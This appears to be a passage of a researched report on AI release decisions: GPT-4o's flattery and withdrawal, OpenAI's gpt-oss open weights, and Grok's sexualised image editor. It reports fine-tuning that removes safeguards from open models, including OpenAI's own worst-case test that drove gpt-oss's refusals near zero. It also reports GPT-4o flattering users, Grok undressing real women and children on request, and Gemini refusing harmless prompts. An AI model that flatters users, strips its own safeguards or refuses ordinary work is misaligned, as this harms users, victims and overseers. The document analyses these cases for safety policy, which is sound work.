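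OpenAI had warnings well before the launch. In March, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had, and he asked colleagues to look into it. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted it to have.

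On this evidence, OpenAI mostly overruled its warnings rather than ignoring them. Its staff discussed the unease about HH and decided that the numbers mattered more. That was a poor decision even given what they knew at the time. The company had a written rule against flattery but no test for it, and taking a few weeks to build one would have delayed only modest improvements to a chatbot that people could already use.

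### The costs of taking a model away

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the whole GPT-4o model for most users without warning. Many protested because they had lost a tool for their work or felt they had lost a friend. By that Sunday, Altman had promised to bring the model back, and it returned for paying customers. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that he admitted it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people relied on.

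*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from that week with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it, for instance at work. One user called it a partner in a creative business and described its sudden loss as a huge blow. Posts that complained about losing the choice of model were more likely to present the protest as a matter of users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest slogan, so they show why some people objected but not how many users felt the same.

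OpenAI gave 15 days' notice when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models had taken on much of GPT-4o's warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, another reason was that officials found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, as they had said in internal meetings.

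More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement or over Altman's handling of it. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. A former family therapist who was attached to her own chatbot persona feared that the shutdown could lead to suicides. Both statements describe a possible lasting harm from withdrawing the model, though neither proves that keeping it was safer. Someone who relies on a chatbot in a crisis may be worse off without it, even if they would have been better off never using it.

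Some users tried to build replacements for GPT-4o, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI still offered the model through its API, which lets software developers use its models in their own products. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that on 17 February the company removed the API version that matched ChatGPT's, leaving a fixed version from November 2024 as the most recent. People who wanted to keep talking to GPT-4o could therefore still find an older version, possibly in a product without ChatGPT's safeguards.

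Withdrawing a model disrupts users more the longer they have used it. The April rollback removed a version that nobody had used for more than about five days, and soon restored the familiar one. By August, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, and users had built working habits and relationships around it. A company that discovers a fault late may still be able to remove the model overnight, but doing so will upset the people who depend on it most.

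Platformer argued that companies should give at least several months' notice before retiring a model, unless it poses a catastrophic risk. That would help people who need time to change how they work, but it would also keep vulnerable users talking to a model the company considers unsafe for them. OpenAI had tried a compromise in September 2025. It kept GPT-4o available for most purposes but began moving some sensitive conversations, where GPT-4o could do the most damage, to another model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. The #Keep4o movement then added this switching to its complaints.

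## OpenAI's gpt-oss models and the release of weights that cannot be recalled

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, described them as the company's first open models since GPT-2, which it had released in stages during 2019. Anyone can download, copy and change the weights, so OpenAI can never recall them. Two days after publishing them, the company took GPT-4o away from the people who depended on it, which it could do because that model ran as a hosted service.

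### GPT-2's four stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued a piece of text by predicting the next word, but withheld the full version for fear of malicious use (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the dangers the company had in mind, including fake news, emails impersonating real people and automated abuse on social media. Some researchers thought withholding the model was a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

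OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Larger versions generally wrote more coherently, so the company wanted experience with each before releasing the next. It planned to use the time to study risks and benefits and watch for misuse. It also hoped that researchers would build defences and that the public would become more suspicious of what it read. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or misuse of the third version could still change its plan for the last one.

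Outside partners studied the model during this time. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found its writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next smaller version and 6.07 for the one below that, and OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to go ahead with the release. But a team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, although the company had estimated in August that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

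OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but it mostly watched public forums, where governments and organised criminals were unlikely to discuss their plans. By then it had less to gain from waiting. It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger language models since August. OpenAI completed the original schedule partly to give other developers an example of a full staged release.

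Releasing a model in stages let OpenAI hold back the next version, but not withdraw one it had already released. A staged release can also end early if someone leaks the weights. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

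### What a developer gives up

The developer of a hosted chatbot can use separate filters to block dangerous requests and answers, ban persistent abusers, and train the model to refuse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that none of these protections is reliable once the weights are public. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the filters and has no account to ban. Further training can remove the refusals, and people have already produced thousands of text models altered in this way. One skilled person can therefore remove a model's safeguards and share the result with many people who could not have done it themselves.

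Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data may also weaken its safeguards by accident. If the original developer then publishes a fix, it protects only the users of products whose makers adopt it.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. If OpenAI had published the April 2025 update of GPT-4o as open weights, it would have had to rely on users' reports, and the version that flattered users would still be in circulation.

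Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. The gpt-oss models produce only text, but their distribution is just as hard to control. The file for the larger model is about 61 gibibytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick. In 2026, Casper and colleagues reported that it was downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The number of users could be higher or lower, because one company may download the file many times and a single copy may serve thousands of people.

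### The delays of summer 2025

In a Reddit question-and-answer session in January 2025, Altman wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open weights, a remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The company planned to publish a model before the end of June, but Altman postponed it until later in the summer for a reason unrelated to safety. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*, he said the researchers had made unexpected progress and needed more time.

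On 11 July, he again postponed the launch, which was due the following week. This time, he wrote, "we need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", as BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* reported. Gizmodo quoted his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, a researcher at OpenAI, likewise said that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

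OpenAI released the models 25 days after Altman's post. Three months before that post, it had given some testers less than a week to test o3, a more capable model that it could withdraw. Spending longer on the less capable models made sense because OpenAI could not correct a mistake after releasing them.

### Testing the model an attacker would make

For several earlier open-weight releases, developers estimated harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker will alter it first. Their team at OpenAI therefore acted as the attacker, assuming one with technical experts and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

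The team trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its abilities. They then trained separate versions to do as well as possible in biology and computer security, and kept all these versions private. They did not train a version for AI self-improvement, the third danger in OpenAI's framework, because the model was not close to the threshold and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

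For comparison they used o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability in both fields. In biology they also tested three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table shows the results for the specially trained versions of gpt-oss-120b.

| Ability tested | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering long questions about biological threats | Better | Worse | Within the margin of error |
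| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | Worse than the experts' consensus | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Worse | Clearly better |
| Professional hacking contests | No comparison | Slightly worse | No comparison |
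| Attacks on simulated networks, without help | No comparison | Both scored zero | No comparison |

The altered model knew a lot about biology but was poor at working out why an experiment had failed, which matters to anyone carrying one out. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

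In computer security, the extra training made little difference. The original model had never refused the security tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, not from a lack of hacking knowledge.

The comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. Wallace and colleagues did not give the Chinese models the same extra training or web access, so an attacker could have improved their performance too. But the study may have understated what an attacker could eventually do with gpt-oss. They acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their software was fairly simple and that further pre-training might restore knowledge OpenAI had filtered out.

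An attacker can also keep the weights and wait for better methods. OpenAI could repeat the study in 2027 and find that gpt-oss had become more dangerous, but it could not withdraw the model. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods before the release, raises another possibility that the study did not cover. A biology start-up with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined might retrain the model for legitimate work and publish the result, which others could then misuse.

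Filtering the training data should give more durable protection, because the model then lacks the dangerous knowledge and doesn't rely on a safeguard that an attacker could switch off. OpenAI had removed hazardous biological material and cut several biology datasets by about half, but gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without those cuts. Casper and colleagues cite other experiments in which filtering worked much better, and suggest that the result may depend on how the developer filters the data.

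### How the results became a decision

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before the release whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in computer security, and whether publishing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model stayed below "High" even after fine-tuning. OpenAI's comparisons suggested that it would add little to what other open models could already do. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the release decision but did not settle it by themselves.

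In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI releases hosted systems at that level with safeguards, as it did in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web. An attacker can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so much of the protection has to come from the limits of the model's own capabilities.

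Outsiders do not know exactly where OpenAI sets its threshold for "High" capability in biology. When METR asked for clear criteria, the company replied that it made a "holistic" judgement, and later that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. The exact threshold matters because o3, the main point of comparison, was itself close to "High". It had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which asks models to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. The judgement that o3 and gpt-oss were below the threshold therefore depended heavily on that kind of skill. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI had to correct the test and rerun it on all of them.

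The outside review improved the study. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and a second test of that skill whose answers were not online. The reviewers also suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covered real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI declined, arguing that this would leave a major gap.

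But OpenAI considered only reviewers' recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, needed the company's approval to publish its account, and did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review therefore supports how OpenAI measured the model's capabilities more than its decision to release the weights.

### Marginal risk

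OpenAI's second question concerned marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already available. The argument for this test is that if an attacker can download an equally dangerous model elsewhere, withholding this one prevents little harm and deprives the public of its benefits.

How much danger a release adds depends on what it is compared with. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that such comparisons need a shared idea of what would have happened without the release, which is often hard to establish. A developer could compare its model with textbooks and search engines, with hosted chatbots or with other open models. Hosted chatbots are a poor baseline for open weights because their developers can block a user or withdraw a model. OpenAI's study tested only the larger gpt-oss model, while the smaller one runs on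 a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. A less capable model may still add to the danger if it is cheap and convenient enough to put existing abilities within reach of many more people.

The baseline also rises as other developers release stronger open models. When SecureBio examined the altered gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek R1 was the strongest open model available, and gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out before OpenAI finished its assessment, so the company added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had released the same model a little earlier, the advance over existing open models would have been larger. A developer that judges only marginal risk can therefore make a release acceptable by waiting for a competitor to publish something similar.

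If every developer reasons this way, small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 100, the best open model scores 60, and developers consider an increase of 4 too small to matter. After ten such releases, anyone can download a model that scores 100. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves, and recommend that developers consider a model's total danger as well as how much it adds to that of existing open models.

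OpenAI's first question did set a limit of that kind, since it would have counted against publishing a model that fine-tuning could raise to "High", whatever its competitors had released. But one company's limit does not bind the others. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, notes that one developer may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. A limit on total danger therefore works only if the leading developers share it. Below that limit, marginal risk is still useful because it can show that a delay would achieve nothing.

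### The case for openness

Open weights allow research that a company might not permit or think of. Outsiders can study a model's internal workings, check its developer's claims and repeat earlier experiments on the same version. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, which allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. OpenAI chose not to train the gpt-oss models to make their written reasoning look acceptable, so that researchers could study whether it reveals misbehaviour.

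Organisations can run an open model on their own computers, without sending private data to another company or relying on an internet connection. A hospital might need both the privacy and the offline access. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored nearly as well as o3. People can also adapt an open model for users its developer has served badly. On a general-knowledge test in several languages, gpt-oss-120b scored 84.6% in French but only 62.4% in Yoruba. A Nigerian university could try to improve the model's Yoruba without asking OpenAI to make it a priority.

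No company can take an open model away once people have copied it. OpenAI did take GPT-4o away from its users, and a small business that builds its work around a hosted model risks the same loss. Tse and colleagues add that open weights spread control over AI beyond a few powerful companies and countries. These benefits depend on the release being permanent, which also makes a mistake impossible to correct.

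The argument is less clear in computer security. Defenders can use open models to search their systems for weaknesses without depending on a few suppliers. But Zhang argues that an attacker needs only one successful method, while a defender has to guard against every method, and cites early polling in which experts tended to think that AI may favour attackers in the short term. The balance may also depend on the size of the model. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power, so the risk from those models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

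Özcan and colleagues found no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models by July 2025, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. The lack of such misuse is evidence that the models already released are safe, but much weaker evidence that more capable ones would be.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In 2026, Casper and colleagues cited estimates that the best open models were about 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, as did Zhang. The gap varies with the task. Zhang notes that Kimi K2.5, an open model, led at searching and browsing the web when it came out in January 2026, though this claim rests on its developer's own report.

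The gap between closed and open models gives society some time to learn about a new ability while companies can still restrict it. If the same gap had applied to biology, open models would have reached the level of ChatGPT Agent between January and July 2026. The estimates of the gap concern general ability, so they don't show that this happened, but they suggest that a favourable result for gpt-oss in 2025 would soon be out of date. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace.

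Public evidence of testing by other open-weight developers has been patchy. Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, according to Özcan and colleagues. The French developer Mistral had a framework for moderating what users type, but no further tests of dangerous capabilities. The Chinese developer Z.AI helped write the 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. That framework gives developers guidance on analysing risks before development, before release and afterwards, but does not report how any particular model performed.

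### Conditions for publishing weights

Tse and colleagues argue that a dangerous capability should trigger action at a lower level in an open model than in a hosted one, because the developer of an open model cannot rely on controls after release. Özcan and colleagues propose several tiers of access, in which a model becomes more open only as evidence of its safety improves. Casper and colleagues list staged deployment as a technical problem that still needs work. They suggest that a developer could begin with partial access, watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or release plan before publishing the weights.

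A developer needs to know whom it is trying to stop before it can decide when a model may move to the next stage. Zhang proposes describing the attacker before testing begins, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model may pass a test designed around a lone novice but fail one designed around a skilled team with a year to work. METR suggests publishing danger thresholds in advance, which would make it harder to change them after seeing the results.

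In the two-period example from earlier, suppose a faulty model does harm only while people can use it. Publishing the weights immediately is then worth 4, because nobody can withdraw the model if it proves harmful. Hosting the model for the first period, then publishing the weights only if no fault appears, is worth 10 if the trial reveals every fault. The difference of 6 is the option value of delaying the irreversible step.

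However, the hosted version may not provide all the benefits of openness. If it provided only half of the usual benefit in the first period and carried the same risk, the total would fall to 6. The trial would then have to catch more than two-thirds of the faults to be better than immediate publication. Hosting is good at revealing faults that ordinary users encounter, such as GPT-4o's flattery. It reveals much less about what attackers could do by retraining the model, because they do not yet have the weights. A developer would still need a study like OpenAI's before publishing the weights.

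## Sexual images made with Grok and the limits of switching a feature off

Grok's developer, xAI, ran the image editor as a service it controlled, so it could restrict the editor for every user, which OpenAI cannot do with gpt-oss. xAI restricted the editor in January 2026, but by then Grok had posted an estimated 3 million sexualised images on the social network X, and the people in them had no way to retrieve every copy.

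### From the rollout to the block

Grok has its own account on X, which xAI owned at the time. A user could tag the account under a stranger's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture. According to Virginia's attorney general, whose lawsuit Rankin (2026) describes in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, xAI made image generation and editing available to all users in December 2025. Newswav dates the editing feature to 29 December.

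Use of Grok to make images rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before this and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Many users asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual positions. Some requests were also meant to degrade the person pictured. Indicator reports that Grok complied with a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor.

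The problem was public by Friday 2 January. An xAI employee posted that the team was looking into tighter safeguards, and the French government accused Grok of producing clearly illegal content, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Grok sexual images draw rebuke, France flags content as illegal* (2026). Replies to users from Grok's account also referred to finding "lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot's reply is poor evidence of what its developer knew.

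On 9 January, about a week after the employee's post, X limited the image tools on its site to paying users. (Conger and colleagues give the date as 8 January, probably because of the time difference.) The limit greatly reduced the number of images, but Futurism noted that subscribers could still undress people in images and that this was still free on Grok's website. On 14 January, twelve days after the post, X announced that it had blocked everyone from asking Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

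### Safeguards and warnings before the launch

xAI's rules already prohibited pornography using real people's likenesses and any sexual content involving children. But Virginia alleges that the company's published instructions to Grok told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. X also had to send the European Union an annual assessment of its service's risks. None of its three assessments covered Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". This evidence shows that xAI had few people to enforce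 its rules, but not whether anyone tested the editor before launch.

Such a test would have been easy. The psychological crises in the GPT-4o cases may affect one user in many thousands, but anyone could produce this fault by asking for it. Red teamers could have used photographs of consenting adults and asked Grok in a few hundred different ways to undress them. If Grok complied only half the time, ten attempts would have had a 99.9% chance of revealing the problem.

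Testing with images of children is harder, because many countries make it a crime to produce sexual images of a child for any reason. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised testers check whether AI models can produce such images. A developer can also test the filter that screens requests on its own, without having the model generate any images. Kerry Smith, head of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material online, said in January that companies must rigorously test whether their AI products can produce these images before selling them.

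xAI had also received warnings. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that Grok was answering requests on X to remove women's clothes by posting pictures of them in underwear or bikinis. That summer, xAI introduced "Spicy Mode", which allowed partial nudity, and a journalist at The Verge found that it made topless videos of Taylor Swift without any request for nudity. The Consumer Federation of America and other groups then asked American regulators to investigate. The May report described almost exactly what happened on a much larger scale seven months later.

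xAI may have known about the weakness and accepted it. It had marketed Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems refused, and Virginia argues that its weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". If so, more testing would not have stopped the launch. A company can reasonably choose to let adults create sexual fiction, but that choice doesn't require it to let them undress strangers in photographs.

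### Two estimates of the number of images

The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the New York Times separately estimated how many of Grok's public images were sexual.

| | CCDH | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January (11 days) | 31 December to 8 January (9 days) |
| Images Grok posted | About 4.6 million | About 4.4 million |
| Images analysed | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January |
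| People counted | Men, women and children | Women |
| Share sexualised | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | 3 million, including 23,000 of children | 1.8 million |

CCDH used AI to help classify its sample, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). It counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 images in the sample were sexualised. Because the sample was large, chance alone would move the estimated total of 3 million by only about 1%. The figure for children is less certain because it depends on 101 images in the sample. Allowing for chance, the total could be anywhere from about 19,000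 to 28,000, and errors in judging age could shift it further.

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and journalists checked a selection by hand. Its total is lower than CCDH's partly because it counted only images of women. Newswav reports that almost 2 million of CCDH's estimated images showed women, which is close to the Times's figure. CCDH also has a history with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech and by January 2026 was appealing against the dismissal of the case. The Times's similar result, reached by a different method, makes it less likely that CCDH exaggerated.

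Classifying the finished pictures could not establish how many showed real people who had not consented, because some users may have altered pictures of themselves, as Musk did, or asked for imaginary people. Vergnolle goes too far in writing that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That number is an estimate, not a minimum, and includes pictures of children in swimwear that may not meet the legal definition. But both totals leave out everything people made privately in Grok's app and on its website. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found sexual images of children aged 11 to 13 that people had made with the app. The totals also don't measure how many different people were victims, how often others viewed the images or how many copies they saved.

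CCDH's estimate works out at about 273,000 sexualised images a day, or 190 a minute, the figure reported in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. About 2,100 of each day's images appeared to show children. If X had switched the editor off on 2 January, when an xAI employee acknowledged the problem, instead of on 8 January, it would have prevented about 1.6 million of these images at that average rate. The true number is probably higher, because the average includes two days before Musk's post. Delaying the launch for a few days of testing would have deprived users of only a few days of picture editing.

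Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok produced that many sexualised images in under four hours on average. The comparison shows how much easier it became to make such material once the tool was part of a social network. Equal numbers do not mean equal harm, however, because the forum's videos were generally far more explicit than a picture of someone in a bikini.

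### Why deleting an image does not undo the harm

Deleting a post from X doesn't remove copies that other people have already saved or shared. Some services can limit the spread of those copies by computing a hash, a short code that identifies the image, and blocking new uploads whose hashes match. This works only on sites that take part, and it cannot remove copies saved on people's phones. It also offers little protection against an editor like Grok's, because a user can make a new picture of the same woman, which will have a different hash.

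Even if every copy of the image disappeared, the victim would still have lived through the abuse. Her colleagues or classmates may remember the picture, and she may not know which of them saw it. In *'It's Torture for the Soul'*, McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues (2021) interviewed 75 victims of sexual image abuse in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Many said the abuse had split their lives into a before and an after. They also described it as constant, because they never knew when the images might reappear or who had seen them. Some withdrew from friends and public life. In *Revenge Porn and Mental Health*, Bates (2017) interviewed 18 women after others had shared intimate images of them, and found post-traumatic stress, anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts.

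Both studies interviewed volunteers, so they cannot show how common such effects are. Most of the research is also about real photographs, and a woman in a fake bikini picture may suffer less than someone whose former partner published a private video. But a fake can harm her in the same way if viewers believe it, and sometimes even if they don't. Being told "anyone can do this to you" may also make her stop posting pictures of herself. The interviews cannot be used to estimate how many of the 3 million images caused serious lasting harm, but even if only one in a thousand did, that would be 3,000 cases.

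### Google's pause of Gemini's images of people

Google had withdrawn an image feature two years earlier. In February 2024, it added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, and users soon found that Gemini could depict Nazi-era German soldiers and America's founding fathers with historically inaccurate ethnicities. Gemini also refused some ordinary requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February, about three weeks after the launch, Google stopped it from making any images of people.

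Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained the fault the next day in a post titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for a footballer would not always produce someone of the same ethnicity, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model also refused harmless prompts because it had become more restrictive than Google intended. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, and Google began restoring it to some paying users in late August, six months later.

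This was also a failure of content testing, which a few dozen historical prompts would probably have revealed. But the harm largely ended with the pause. People kept copies of the pictures, which might still mislead someone about history, and Google was considerably embarrassed. But the soldiers were imaginary, so the copies did not sexually humiliate a real person. Each day's delay at X created more victims, whereas the late withdrawal of Gemini's feature harmed Google more than anyone else.

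Google also went further than X by switching off all images of people while its engineers worked on the fault, which took away many harmless uses for half a year. X first kept the editor available to subscribers, then tried to block only edits involving certain clothing. A narrow block preserves more of what users enjoy, but its designers have to anticipate every way of wording a request. When a harm lasts, it makes more sense to switch off the whole function first and restore the harmless parts after testing them.

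### xAI's defence and tests of the block

xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company. In November 2026, it said that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok, and that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It takes action against their accounts and informs the police. In January, an X spokesperson had similarly said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as those who uploaded it, according to TechSpot.

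The users who asked for these pictures bear responsibility, and prosecuting them may deter others. But holding users responsible makes more sense for ordinary photo-editing software than for Grok. People using older software needed time and skill to make a fake, and then had to find somewhere to publish it. Grok made and published the image in response to a one-sentence request. The requests were also visible in public posts, and users needed no special trick to get around the safeguards. The company's response does not seem prompt, since it took longer than OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025.

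The block of 14 January only partly worked. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, while the app and website continued to make sexual content in private. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when reporters told it that the people shown had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. Whether people made them before or after the block, the company had not removed them.

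Ofcom, the British communications regulator, gives a more favourable account of the separate app and website. It says that soon after the investigation of X began in January, the company acted to stop people using them to make or view pictures of real people in revealing clothes. The company may have done this after the Times ran its tests. It later blocked British users from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image tools. An outside group could check whether the block works by sending Grok the same requests each month on X, the app and the website, and publishing how often it complied.

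### Investigations and lawsuits

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January, and authorities in several other countries opened investigations. The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry, and Paris prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X to include the images.

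These investigations have moved much more slowly than the images spread. In October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X had broken the law. It also could not investigate how people made illegal images with the separate Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. The European investigation was still open in early December. X's earlier fine under the same European law, €120 million in December 2025, was for deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and denying data to researchers. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* lists only one other fine under that law so far, against the online shop Temu.

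Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia accuses the companies of misleading the public about their safeguards, including in what X said in January about its new restrictions. It wants them to pay $2,500 for each wilful violation and give up any profits from their conduct. The penalty for 10,000 wilful violations would be $25 million. Like the eight states suing OpenAI, Virginia may not have to prove harm to any particular person.

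### Laws that act before and after a release

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The removal requirement took effect on 19 May 2026, four months after the Grok scandal. Had it applied in January, it would have helped some of the victims, but at that month's average rate Grok would have posted about 546,000 more sexualised images in the 48 hours allowed for removing one.

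The removal rule applies only after an image exists and the person in it has found it. Its threat of punishment may also discourage people from publishing such images, but the rule does not require developers to test an image editor before launch. It generally covers nudity and explicit sexual acts, so it would not cover many of Grok's bikini pictures.

The EU has amended its AI Act to cover the developer's conduct before release. Since 2 December 2026, companies have been banned from putting AI systems on the EU market that are meant to create child sexual abuse material, or to show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the ban also covers systems without reasonable measures to prevent such content, and people who use a system to create it. The rule on reasonable measures matters most for general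 tools like Grok, which have many legitimate uses. The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* quotes Michael McNamara, who helped lead the legislation through the European Parliament, as saying that victims had previously been "left to seek a remedy".

Paul, Weiss, another law firm, advises developers to filter their training data and to check both requests and results. Checking both helps because a user may describe nudity in innocent words, but nudity is harder to disguise in the finished picture.

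No regulator has to approve an image generator before its launch. The developer decides whether its safeguards are reasonable, and the authorities can intervene if they disagree. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The guidelines will need to clarify what "intimate parts" covers, since the term may not include an ordinary bikini picture.

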